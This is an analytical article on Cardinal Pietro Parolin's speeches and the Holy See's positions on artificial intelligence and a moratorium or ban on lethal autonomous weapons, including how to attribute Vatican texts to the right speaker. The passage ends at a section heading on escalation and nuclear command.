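# Cardinal Pietro Parolin on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

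## Parolin's office and how the Holy See speaks

As Secretary of State of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, Cardinal Pietro Parolin is the pope's chief aide for government and diplomacy. He has held the post since 2013, first under Pope Francis and since May 2025 under Pope Leo XIV. In speeches at the United Nations and elsewhere since 2024, he has called for international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) and tied them to human dignity, which in Catholic teaching means the worth every person has as a creature of God, whatever their abilities or usefulness. Part of his appeal concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a binding definition of these weapons.

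Parolin is one of several people who speak for the Vatican on AI and autonomous weapons, and much of what circulates under his name or title is not his own. Some of it is papal text that he signed, and some comes from a colleague with a similar title.

### Career

Born in 1955 in Schiavon, in northern Italy, Parolin entered the seminary at 14 and became a priest in 1980. The Holy See's official biography, *Parolin Card. Pietro*, then describes a standard path for a papal diplomat: he studied at the Pontifical Ecclesiastical Academy, where the Church trains its envoys, entered the diplomatic service in July 1986, and served in Nigeria and Mexico. In November 2002 he became undersecretary for relations with states, roughly a deputy foreign minister. The biography emphasizes his work on Vietnam and on relations with Israel.

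In September 2003 Parolin led the Holy See's delegation to a conference in Vienna on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (Parolin, *Intervention of Monsignor Pietro Parolin*, 2003). The treaty bans nuclear test explosions, but it cannot enter into force until certain states ratify it. Some governments had meanwhile declared moratoria, or temporary halts to testing, which they could end whenever they liked, whereas a treaty in force would bind them. Parolin welcomed the moratoria but said that such unilateral measures "cannot take the place of signature and ratification" (Holy See, 2003).

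Three years later he addressed the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. In his *Intervention by the Holy See at the 50th General Conference* (2006), Parolin defends the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the only multilateral legal instrument then available that aimed at a world without nuclear weapons. He also backs stronger inspections and insists that diplomacy can resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Parolin, by then Secretary of State, returned to the test-ban conference to deliver the *Intervention during Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Conference* (2019). It was the eleventh such meeting, and the treaty was still not in force.

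The Holy See now asks for a moratorium on autonomous weapons while states negotiate a binding treaty. As with nuclear testing, it welcomes a pause but mainly wants the treaty. The evidence doesn't show that Parolin carried this idea over from nuclear testing, because these speeches reflect the delegation's position more than the speaker's. It is safer to conclude that he has first-hand experience of this kind of negotiation. The Holy See addresses the atomic agency's general conference regularly, with different speakers. Monsignor Ettore Balestrero, by then in Parolin's old post, delivered the *Intervention by the Holy See at the 54th General Conference* (2010). Monsignor Daniel Pacho, another undersecretary, delivered the *Statement of the Holy See to the 67th General Conference* (2023), and Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the foreign minister, delivered the *Statement of the Holy See to the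 68th General Conference* (2024). All of them, including Parolin, open by conveying the pope's "best wishes and cordial greetings" in nearly identical sentences.

In August 2009 Pope Benedict XVI sent Parolin to Venezuela as nuncio, the papal equivalent of an ambassador. Francis named him Secretary of State on 31 August 2013, and he took office on 15 October. The job is broader than that of an American secretary of state. Phil Lawler, in Catholic Culture's *Is a change looming for the Vatican’s second-in-command?*, compares it to a prime minister's, since the Secretariat of State coordinates all the other Vatican departments as well as running foreign policy.

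Lawler was writing in October 2026, amid rumours that Leo might replace Parolin. The appointment lapses when a pope dies, and Leo had kept Parolin in office. The pope was then diagnosed with cancer, and Parolin became more visible. On 15 October he received the president of the Dominican Republic in the first state visit of the pontificate to take place without the pope. Kathpress' *Erster Staatsbesuch im Vatikan ohne Papst Leo XIV* reports that the Vatican press office called the meeting an "audience", a word it otherwise reserves for the pope's meetings with heads of state and government. The same day, Secolo d'Italia's *Parolin* (2026) quoted Parolin as saying that he was still worried about Leo's health and that the pope would adjust his pontificate if he had to. Il Giornale's *Il polverone su Parolin* (2026) reports that the remark annoyed people in the Vatican.

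Parolin was still Secretary of State in early December 2026, despite all this. Lawler conceded that Leo had shown no sign of dissatisfaction. Correo's *Papa León XIV en Perú* (2026) reported that in November Parolin travelled with the pope to Peru, where the prime minister met him as Secretary of State. In December, *Cardenal Pietro Parolin*, a profile on the Spanish-language Catholic news site InfoVaticana, still listed the post as his current one.

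### The Holy See among states

"The Vatican" can mean either Vatican City or the Holy See. Vatican City is a small territory created by a treaty with Italy in 1929. The Holy See, which is far older, is the pope's governing authority over the Catholic Church. Both have legal personality under international law, but only the Holy See exchanges ambassadors, and it represents Vatican City abroad. The Holy See Mission's *The Holy See Celebrates 54 Years as Permanent Observer* calls the territory "almost a pedestal" for the Holy See. When Parolin addresses governments, he speaks for the Holy See, which can sign treaties as the equal of a state.

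The Holy See is an unusual sort of equal. AgenSIR's *Leone XIV* (2026) reported that Leo XIV, speaking to new ambassadors on 3 December 2026, described a diplomacy that offers the dignity of every man and woman without military, political or economic advantages. This both helps and hurts the Holy See's case on autonomous weapons. It has no arms industry to protect, so nobody can easily accuse it of seeking an advantage, but it also gives up nothing by asking others to disarm.

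The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 6 April 1964, which means it may speak in the General Assembly but not vote there. Its mission to the UN says the Holy See prefers this status to full membership because it wants to stay neutral in particular political disputes. The head of the mission is also called the permanent observer.

The details matter more than they might seem to. A General Assembly resolution of July 2004, reproduced in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* (2004), sets out what the observer may do. It may:

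- speak in the general debate, the yearly round of speeches by national leaders
- reply to other speakers
- circulate its papers as official documents
- co-sponsor draft resolutions, but only those that mention the Holy See

The Holy See may not vote or put forward candidates in the UN General Assembly. It can speak in support of an ordinary resolution on AI or autonomous weapons, but it cannot sponsor one.

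The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* on the resolution explains that the restrictions do not apply at UN conferences open to "all States". There the Holy See can vote and stand for election like any other participant. If the General Assembly convened such a conference to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, the Holy See would have a vote on the text.

So far the main talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel to soldiers or indiscriminate toward civilians. It consists of a short framework and a set of protocols, each covering one type of weapon, such as landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. States can add a protocol to deal with a new weapon, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used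 them widely. Campaigners often cite that case as a precedent. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, at first informally and from 2017 in a group of governmental experts.

The Holy See is a party to the CCW, so it participates fully in the Geneva talks. The parties include the military powers that would have to accept the limits, and they decide by consensus, which lets a single government hold up an agreement. In New York a majority can pass a resolution, but the Holy See has no vote there.

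### Whose words are they?

Three kinds of text carry Parolin's name, and they are worth very different amounts as evidence of what he thinks.

The best evidence of Parolin's own views is the lectures, homilies and interviews in which he speaks as himself. These include his speeches on AI to the Centesimus Annus foundation, a Vatican body that promotes Catholic social teaching. In remarks for the sixtieth anniversary of the Holy See's UN observer mission, in September 2024, he explained the Holy See's presence among states by a "logic of service towards the little ones and those who have no voice" (Vatican News, 2024). This reason is pastoral, whereas the mission describes its own status in terms of legal personality and neutrality. But even in these remarks Parolin draws partly on an earlier pope, Paul VI, so not every idea in them is his own.

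Parolin's addresses for the Holy See are statements of policy that he delivers as head of a delegation. In his *Statement by Cardinal Pietro Parolin, Secretary of State of the Holy See* (2024), given at a UN meeting on nuclear disarmament, the grammatical subject is "the Holy See", which welcomes the occasion and "reaffirms its condemnation" of nuclear threats. His 2024 address to the General Assembly, whose topics included AI and disarmament, is also a policy statement.

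The pace at which these texts appear is another reason for caution about attributing them to Parolin personally. According to the Holy See Mission's newsletter (2024), he issued five statements between 23 and 28 September 2024, on subjects ranging from sea-level rise to drug-resistant infections. He also has a government to run, so he very probably did not draft them all himself. The same newsletter describes interns who attend UN meetings and write reports, which the mission reviews and sends to the Vatican's central offices. An address of this kind is good evidence of a position that Parolin answers for and presumably accepts, but it does little to establish who thought of the argument.

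Readers learn least about Parolin from the papal messages he only signs. In July 2025 he signed a message from Leo XIV to the AI for Good summit, a UN gathering in Geneva. His signature shows that the message went out through his office. The Vatican's website lists it in the Holy See's *Intervenciones del Secretario de Estado, S. Em. el Card. Pietro Parolin* (2025), an index of the Secretary of State's interventions. The entry identifies the message as Leo's, but someone who works from the heading alone will attribute the pope's words to the cardinal.

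A reasonable rule is to credit an argument to Parolin personally when he makes it in his own name and without quoting a pope for it. An argument that appears only in a delegation's address is the Holy See's, with Parolin as its spokesman. This rule will sometimes give him too little credit, since a Secretary of State can shape a policy text or a papal message without any visible sign of his role.

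### The other speakers

Archbishop Paul Gallagher's words are the easiest to mistake for Parolin's. He works under Parolin in the Secretariat of State and often speaks at the same venues on the same subjects. He was still secretary for relations with states and international organizations in late October 2026, according to Glatz (2026), in *Election cycle will influence when pope heads to US*. Journalists call him the foreign minister.

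The permanent missions rank below Gallagher. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the former undersecretary, has represented the Holy See in Geneva, where the CCW meets, since Francis sent him there in 2023. His mission delivers most of the technical statements on autonomous weapons. The New York mission covers the General Assembly and its committees when visiting officials such as Parolin are not there. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia headed it in September 2024, when he gave a statement on nuclear testing three weeks before Parolin arrived.

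Cardinal Michael Czerny, not Parolin, is president of the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which brings together several dicasteries (Vatican departments). A headline that begins "Vatican AI chief" would therefore mean Czerny. On 23 November 2026 he spoke at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome about new forms of slavery in the age of AI and about teaching young people to love truth. Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* summarised the speech.

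The main teaching documents on AI come from other Vatican departments and the pope. Two departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, the January 2025 doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence. *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), was released on 25 May 2026 and addresses the protection of the human person in the age of AI.

Press coverage of a speech on 26 September 2023 shows how attribution can go wrong. Gallagher addressed the General Assembly that day, while Pacho spoke to the atomic agency in Vienna. Gallagher called for talks on a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, with a moratorium until the talks ended, and favoured an international organization to promote the peaceful use of AI. The Associated Press report, carried by Newsday (2023), correctly calls him the Holy See's foreign minister, but the photo caption calls him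 "The Holy See Secretary of State", which is Parolin's title.

The slip is easy to make because the titles "Secretary for Relations with States" and "Secretary of State" are so similar. It is also hard to catch, because Parolin could plausibly have said everything in the speech. Anyone who trusts the caption will date Parolin's call for a moratorium to 2023, a year before his own address to the Assembly. They will also credit him with Gallagher's argument that no machine can really weigh the ethics of what it does, because that kind of judgement belongs to people alone. The report's line that nobody should entrust a decision about a person's life and future to an algorithm comes from Pope Francis, whom Gallagher was quoting.

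## Human dignity and machine judgement

Parolin explained his view of AI most fully in two speeches in 2024. He delivered *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to an international conference of the Centesimus Annus foundation in June, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to the foundation's US affiliate in September. He speaks as himself in both, but draws on Pope Francis throughout and in places repeats him almost word for word without attribution.

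### Four types of AI

In June Parolin divided AI into four types:

- Predictive AI finds patterns in past data and extends them to new cases, as in stock trading or medical diagnosis. It becomes unreliable when events stop resembling the past.
- Anomaly-based AI learns what is regular and flags departures from it. This helps against cyberattacks that fixed rules would miss.
- Decision AI sorts large amounts of data by features that a programmer has specified, then suggests what to do.
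- Generative AI produces text, images or other output that resembles the examples in its training data.

The types overlap, since a chatbot that ranks job applicants is both generative AI and decision AI. Parolin may have had help with the technical passages. In late August 2026 he told reporters that he had "only recently discovered" AI and that talking to it had astounded him, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Parolin* (2026).

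In one of those passages, Parolin repeats Francis's mistaken claim that generative AI merely searches its data and repackages what it finds, though his main argument doesn't depend on it. A language model normally builds new text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. Parolin's own definition, a few lines earlier, is closer to the truth, and by September he was describing systems that venture into creativity.

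In his argument about decision AI, Parolin notes that the world produces several tens of gigabytes of data per person per day. People can't review that much, so they hand more of the work to machines, and he speaks of the "inevitability" of some machine autonomy. This makes it hard to establish who should answer for a bad result. He had no solution in June, and in September he listed the attribution of responsibility among the open questions.

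Parolin also wants people to keep the gravest decisions. This is compatible with the point about volume only if someone can tell grave decisions from routine ones, and he offers no test for doing so. A rule that refuses a million loans does not look routine, even though refusing any one of them does.

### Why technology is not neutral

Parolin said in June that no technology is "neutral", because people make it and their choices reflect the values of their time. This closely follows *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), the pope's message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024.

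Francis went further in his address to the G7 leaders on 14 June 2024, which the Holy See Press Office published in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He said that every technology arranges power, because it lets some people act and prevents others from acting. He also called AI above all a tool, whose benefit or harm depends on its use. His example of software that helps judges decide whether to grant prisoners home confinement shows how both can be true. A judge can use the software well or badly, but even a careful judge relies on someone else's choice of which data to count, such as the ethnic origin and credit rating that Francis mentions.

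Parolin therefore asks what forms of power an AI system enables, whose interests it promotes and who is accountable for it. These questions are more useful than just saying that technology isn't neutral, because a regulator could put them to a company.

Parolin places himself between people who expect AI to bring catastrophe and people who expect it to solve every problem. His "middle ground" is to use AI to improve human life, under cultural, social and political control. Few people would object to that, but he also raises more specific concerns. He worries that AI will let companies replace less-skilled workers and push down wages. He cites an estimate that training GPT-3 used 700,000 litres of fresh water for cooling, and says that tracking the big technology companies' water use should be mandatory. He also wants education for all ages, because he thinks laws work better when the public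 understands the machines.

### Choice and decision

Parolin's central argument starts from a distinction that Francis drew at the G7. A machine makes a "technical choice" among possibilities, using set criteria or statistical inference. People choose too, but they can also decide "in their hearts", and a decision demands a practical evaluation. Francis connected this with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' term for practical wisdom. Parolin took up the passage later that month. Put together from both of his speeches, his argument runs:

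1. A machine selects an option by calculating from data and criteria.
2. A decision also draws on reasons that the calculation may leave out, such as the common good and the worth of every human life.
3. Weighing such reasons takes moral judgement, which people have and machines lack.
4. So people must make the gravest decisions, above all those about life and death.

Most of this argument comes from Francis. He made the first step at the G7 and the third in his peace message, where he wrote that human moral judgement is more than "a complex collection of algorithms". He also drew the conclusion, telling the G7 that decisions must always stay with the human person, and he applied this to autonomous weapons.

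Parolin's main addition is in the second step, where he names the common good and the equal worth of lives as reasons a calculation would miss. Francis had not specified such reasons at the G7, though in the peace message he named compassion, mercy and forgiveness as values that algorithms must not set aside. Parolin's version suits public decisions better, because a ministry or a hospital ought to be able to give his reasons, while the values Francis named are things one person shows another.

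The argument is also weak because Parolin says only that a calculation "may" exclude these reasons. An engineer could answer that the system should be programmed to include them, for example by counting every life equally. The argument then depends on its third step, that machines lack the capacity for moral judgement, which Parolin asserted in September without supporting it.

### A hard case: triage

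Triage, the ranking of patients when there isn't enough care for everyone, is a good test of Parolin's argument, though he doesn't discuss it. Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and four patients who need it. Its software estimates each patient's chances with and without the bed. The hospital has checked the results and found that the software's rankings save more lives than those of its doctors, who are tired and often disagree. If a doctor must still have the final say, and sometimes overrules the software for the worse, some patients will die so that a human being can decide, and it is hard to see how that respects their dignity.

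Two replies from the speeches are weak. Parolin warned that predictions fail when conditions change, which is a good reason to watch the software closely, especially when a new disease appears. But his warning is about accuracy, and new diseases confuse doctors too. Francis said that people keep developing and can surprise us, which a machine cannot take into account. This matters much more for a prisoner who may have reformed than for a patient with hours to live.

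A better reply is that the software can estimate who will survive but cannot settle whether the bed should go to the patient in most danger, the one most likely to recover or the one with the most years ahead. Someone has to choose that rule, and the choice depends on what each life is worth and what the hospital owes the public. This is a decision in Parolin's sense, even if the hospital buys the software without noticing that it has made one. Dignity also limits which rules are acceptable. If a person's worth doesn't depend on usefulness, the hospital must not favour patients with jobs over patients with disabilities.

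But once people have chosen the rule, the software might apply it more fairly than a doctor who has taken a liking to one patient. People would then govern the system and answer for it without making each decision themselves. Francis left room for this when he asked for "proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs". Parolin's September wording, that technology "should never replace human judgment in matters of life and death", is stricter. Read literally, it would leave the final decision to the doctor even when more patients would die as a result, and his argument does not justify that in medicine.

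A doctor who approves every software ranking without reading it is not a safeguard. Pope Francis warned about software that in practice determines the final decision, no matter who signs the form.

### *Antiqua et Nova* on intelligence

Parolin's third step would fail if machines could acquire moral judgement. The Vatican's doctrine department and its department for culture and education addressed this question in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), four months after his second speech.

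The two departments argue that "intelligence" means different things in people and in machines. AI researchers use the word functionally. In the Turing test, for example, a machine counts as intelligent if a person cannot distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The departments hold that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. Following Thomas Aquinas, they divide it into *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning. They add that it develops through a body and through relationships, so someone can learn from an illness or a reconciliation in a way that no device working only with data can. They conclude that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that only human beings are moral agents.

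A sceptic could reply that this describes how people come to judge well, and doesn't prove that nothing else could. The departments themselves hedge at one point, writing that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". Leo XIV's message to the AI for Good summit, *Message of the Holy Father* (2025), which Parolin only signed, repeats the claim almost exactly but drops "currently". The Diocese of Scranton quotes the passage. "Currently" limits the claim to today's systems, so a better system could refute it, and dropping the word makes the claim sound permanent. It isn't clear whether anyone intended the change.

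The departments' argument about dignity is safer because no advance in AI can disprove it: it doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. The departments say that a person's worth comes from being created in God's image and not from any skill, so an unconscious patient has as much worth as a surgeon. This also explains why they dislike close comparisons between people and machines, which may lead people to value one another by output. Those who reject the theology need another basis for dignity, and the departments offer human rights as common ground. But the equal worth of patients does not show that a person, rather than a machine, must rank them.

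The departments go further on responsibility than Parolin had. They want someone to be accountable at every stage where AI is used, and human decision-makers to bear ultimate responsibility. Developers and users share responsibility, and organisations remain legally accountable. How to divide the blame among a software company, a hospital and a doctor remains an open question.

Parolin did not issue the note, but Periódico Avenida (2025) reports that he cited it on 21 March 2025 in a speech at the Vatican about AI and children. The note and his 2024 speeches draw on the same passage of Francis's G7 address, so they could resemble each other without either borrowing from the other.

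### The Rome Call

The Rome Call for AI Ethics addresses companies and public bodies directly. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned mainly with bioethics, launched it in February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government joined at the start. Signatories accept six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The academy still promotes the Call. In May 2026 its president, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, said it "finds very strong confirmation today" (Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Archbishop Pegoraro*, 2026).

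Francis told the G7 that he welcomed it because people with different values can still find shared principles for resolving particular dilemmas, even if they never agree on how to rank those values. He called this kind of ethical restraint on algorithms "algor-ethics".

Parolin endorsed the Call in September 2024. He named Microsoft, IBM and the Food and Agriculture Organization as partners, and summed it up as a demand that AI add to human creativity rather than compete with it. Neither speech suggests that he helped write it or signed it.

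In June he had expressed a reservation about algor-ethics, which he described as an ethics of intention that treats AI as a moral agent. He said it needed an ethics of consequences beside it. The part about moral agency is strange because it doesn't match Francis's account and contradicts what *Antiqua et Nova* would say seven months later, so it may be a slip in drafting or translation. But Parolin is right that good intentions aren't enough, and the same criticism applies to the Rome Call.

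Signatories face no penalty for ignoring the principles, and companies can decline to sign. Francis wrote in the peace message that presuming designers will act ethically is not enough, and he called for a binding treaty. Supporters of voluntary principles can reply that the principles give employees, customers and journalists a public standard to hold a company to, and that legislators can later turn the standard into law. But outsiders can hold a company to the standard only if they can find out what it is doing.

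Parolin seems to regard voluntary rules as a minimum. In June he asked for an international agreement, "at least in the form of a voluntary code of conduct". He argued that most generative AI companies are outside Europe and so escape the European Union's AI Act. In fact, the Act also covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, though it does not regulate most of their conduct elsewhere.

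### A darker tone

In his March 2025 speech on children, Parolin said that AI could improve their safety and education but could also bring cyberbullying, addiction and online exploitation.

In November 2025, Cardinal Parolin warned that humanity risks "its own extinction", according to a Vatican News report that the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church reposted (*Cardinal Parolin*, 2025). The warning came in a message to a conference on the dignity of children and adolescents in the age of AI, which the Italian children's helpline Telefono Azzurro and an associated foundation scheduled for 12 November in Rome (Telefono Azzurro, *The Dignity of Children and Adolescents in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

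Parolin asked whether humanity stands at the threshold of a new era or will "bring about their own extinction through the introduction of artificial forms of life". He then asked whether people will "degenerate into mere simulations" that no longer recognise human dignity. He doesn't explain in the quoted passages what "artificial forms of life" are, and the second question suggests that he had moral decline in mind at least as much as physical death. In the report's other, milder passages, he acknowledges the opportunities of technology, calls for cooperation across disciplines and cultures, and ends with Francis's assurance that people are free to limit and direct technology. Taken together, the passages are weak evidence that Parolin expects AI to wipe out humanity, but he did raise the possibility in an official message, which he had not done in either 2024 speech.

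His next major statement came at the presentation of Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026. Leo had signed it ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour. In excerpts published by The Tablet as *'The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine'* (2026), Leo describes a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and humanity live together. Bernardelli (2026), in *'Magnifica Humanitas'*, names truth, work and freedom as the encyclical's main concerns, and reports that Leo thinks a few rules will not be enough against "new monopolies" over data. At the presentation Leo said that AI must be "disarmed", by which he meant freed from whatever makes it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death", not only from its use in weapons (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *Artificial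 intelligence needs to be disarmed*, 2026).

Parolin moderated the event, while Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and Michael Czerny presented the text. In his opening address, *Discorso di apertura* (2026), he said that technical power is accumulating so fast that it risks outrunning the ability of institutions, and even of individual conscience, to direct it. He called this gap between technical power and moral wisdom "perhaps" the deepest challenge in the encyclical. Arocho Esteves (2026), in *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ a call for moral wisdom in the age of AI*, gives an English version in which the power of AI "accumulates risks exceeding the capacity of individual conscience". In the Italian, "risks" is a verb, and Parolin is describing a danger that has not necessarily come about. The English could be misread as saying that AI is accumulating risks.

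Parolin credited the idea to the theologian Romano Guardini, whom he had already quoted in June 2024 as saying that modern man "has power over things, but not yet over his own power". Critics could object that people have said the same of every powerful technology, and that institutions often caught up. Parolin's emphasis on speed partly answers this objection. Institutions usually make rules after seeing harm, which fails if the technology has changed again before the rules arrive. He gives no evidence that AI has reached that point, which may be why he speaks of a risk.

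Parolin still held a middle position in August 2026, when he told reporters that new technologies, including AI, are good in themselves but "ambivalent", and complained that people too often use them only to make money. He sounded more alarmed on 16 September at a conference in the Italian parliament, just after a researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. According to The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI*, he urged those involved to "stop and genuinely reflect" on the consequences of AI, and said it seemed to him that "the future of humanity is really at stake here".

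The following day the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo ran a report headlined with Parolin's warning that AI is all head and no heart (Adibuah, *Cardeal Parolin alerta sobre ameaças da inteligência artificial*, 2026). Francis had drawn a similar contrast at the G7. Parolin also said that he doesn't use AI to write his homilies.

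## The case for banning lethal autonomous weapons

Parolin's *Leaving no one behind*, his address to the UN General Assembly on 28 September 2024, is mostly about poverty, migration and wars from Ukraine to Sudan. It has about a page on artificial intelligence, including two paragraphs on autonomous weapons.

Parolin quotes what Francis told the G7 leaders in June. Francis wanted states to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", and he added that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Parolin mentions a ban only when quoting the pope. He says the Holy See wants an ethical reflection involving all states, a binding framework for both civilian and military technology, and a moratorium on the use of these weapons.

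The Holy See probably wanted no less than the pope did. Six months earlier, Archbishop Balestrero had urged the expert group in Geneva to prioritize prohibiting and regulating the weapons, as Merlo (2024) reports in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*. Parolin more likely asked governments for what they could start on immediately and left the final aim to Francis.

### Four demands

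Vatican speakers make four demands about these weapons, and it is easy to run them together:

- Human control is a standard for armies: a person who can judge and answer for the act decides on the use of force. A government could adopt it tomorrow without any treaty.
- A moratorium is a pause, which any government can end by itself.
- A binding treaty creates legal duties, but its content is open. It could prohibit the weapons or merely require armies to test them.
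- A ban prohibits the weapons outright, either all of them or certain kinds.

Vatican texts differ on what the moratorium would cover. Parolin asked for a moratorium on use. A year later, in a statement to the Security Council, the Holy See (2025) asked for one on "development or use", and Monsignor Daniel Pacho again included development in February 2026, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). A moratorium on use alone would let armies keep building and stockpiling the weapons, and a government that has paid for ten thousand drones has a good reason to end the pause. A halt to development would prevent that, but inspectors could hardly verify it, since a remotely piloted drone may need only a software update to become autonomous. Parolin doesn't explain his narrower wording, which may just be loose drafting.

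The texts also differ on the scope of the ban. In October 2024 the Holy See welcomed the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a treaty by 2026 against autonomous weapons "that operate without human control or supervision". Such a treaty would seem to allow a weapon that picks its own targets while a supervisor watches. In a statement of 22 May, the Holy See (2025) supported a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons, without limiting the ban to those that lack human control or supervision.

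Leo XIV made his own appeal on 30 October 2026, two weeks before a major Geneva conference on the weapons. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, quotes him in English as encouraging states there "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". A moratorium would count as such a step. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human "oversight". The Italian text, Leo XIV's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), uses *controllo*, which can mean either oversight or control. Someone who oversees a weapon may only be watching it. Diplomats argue over this sort of wording, and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a session in which they debated what "context-appropriate human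 judgment and control" means.

### The moral argument

Parolin inherited this policy. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, delivered the *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013) a month after Parolin took office. He also addressed the CCW's meeting of experts in May 2014, which began the Geneva talks (Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi*, 2014).

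The argument starts from the law of war, which requires attackers to make two judgements. Distinction means telling fighters and military objects apart from civilians and attacking only the former. Proportionality means holding back when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See holds that both take moral judgement, which machines lack, and that someone must be answerable for the deaths, which a machine can't be. It concludes that people may not delegate the decision to kill to machines.

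Popes and diplomats have borrowed the wording from one another. Francis seems to have followed his diplomats when he used the line about "a complex collection of algorithms" in his peace message, since it had already appeared in a 2021 statement by the Holy See's ambassador in Geneva, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*.

A working paper that the Holy See submitted in Geneva in November 2026 repeats two passages from Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* nearly word for word. In the first, Leo wrote that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation, because it takes conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person. He ruled out handing machines any irreversible decision, lethal or not. PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) quotes this passage. In the second, he wrote that lethal force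 must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", in the English given by Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) quotes both passages from the working paper without mentioning the encyclical.

### Machines that fight more lawfully

In *The Church’s call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, the Catholic bishops of England and Wales insist on human supervision of autonomous weapons, though they grant that a machine might obey the laws of war better than a soldier does. They write that such weapons may be more precise, kill fewer civilians and reduce the part that fear and vengeance play in battle. But they quote the Holy See's answer that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable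 nor programmable" even if soldiers often fail to show them.

This answer could stop being true as machines improve, and so could the claim in *Antiqua et Nova* about moral discernment. A soldier's capacity for compassion also does not help a civilian whom the soldier shoots out of fear.

The Holy See could give mercy more weight in its argument. The law of war allows soldiers to kill certain people but doesn't require them to. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep, or sees that the fighter in front of him is about fifteen, can let him live. A machine that applied the law perfectly but had no other restraint would shoot them both. Programmers could build in some restraint, but they would have to decide in advance who deserves it. The strength of this argument depends on how often soldiers hold back, and on how many more civilians they kill through panic or anger than machines would. The bishops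 say only that machines "may" do better, so neither side has settled the comparison.

The Holy See objects that nobody recognises the victim as a person, which would be true of even the most accurate weapon, so its case doesn't depend on the number of deaths. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, shares this view and complains that lives end "without any sobriety or realization of the weight of the decision". But an artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't see its victims either, and the law allows artillery. The Holy See is at least consistent, since its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* quotes an earlier complaint that remote control has dulled people's sense of the devastation weapons cause. However, if the problem is distance from the victim, autonomous weapons are the extreme of a trend that has continued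 for centuries, and it becomes harder to explain why a ban should start exactly there.

### Commanders and responsibility

The US Defense Department thinks people can stay responsible without controlling each attack. ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator* quotes a March 2026 briefing paper, which says that human judgement over force requires people to be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", but does not require "manual human control of the weapon system". On this view, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for the result, as with a homing missile.

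Balestrero's reply in March 2024 was that machines cannot "be held accountable for their actions". That is true, but nobody proposes to hold the machines accountable. Other Vatican speakers have given better replies, about how delegating decisions to machines affects people. Leo warned in December 2025 that political and military leaders increasingly shirk responsibility as machines take over decisions about life and death, according to Payne's *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (2026). Pacho thought that losing this burden makes it easier to start a war. In the November working paper, PCh24.pl reports, the Holy See warns that relying too much on automated assessments can weaken people's judgement even when they are formally in charge.

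How far the Defense Department is right depends on the mission. A commander can foresee fairly well what a weapon will hit if it searches one known stretch of road for ten minutes, but not if a swarm searches a city for two days. The commander can then be held responsible for releasing the swarm, but can't have judged any of the killings, because nobody knew who would come along. Rules could therefore limit how long and how widely a weapon may search. The worry about responsibility supports such strict limits better than it supports a total ban.

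Leo also wants states to define responsibility at every stage, from the designers of a system to the people who rely on it. Balthasar (2026) likewise argues in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds* that oversight must cover a weapon's whole life, not only the moment of attack. Leo wants these earlier checks in addition to a human decision to kill, whereas the Defense Department, under its similar-sounding "broader human involvement", accepts earlier human decisions in place of that one.

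### Escalation and nuclear command

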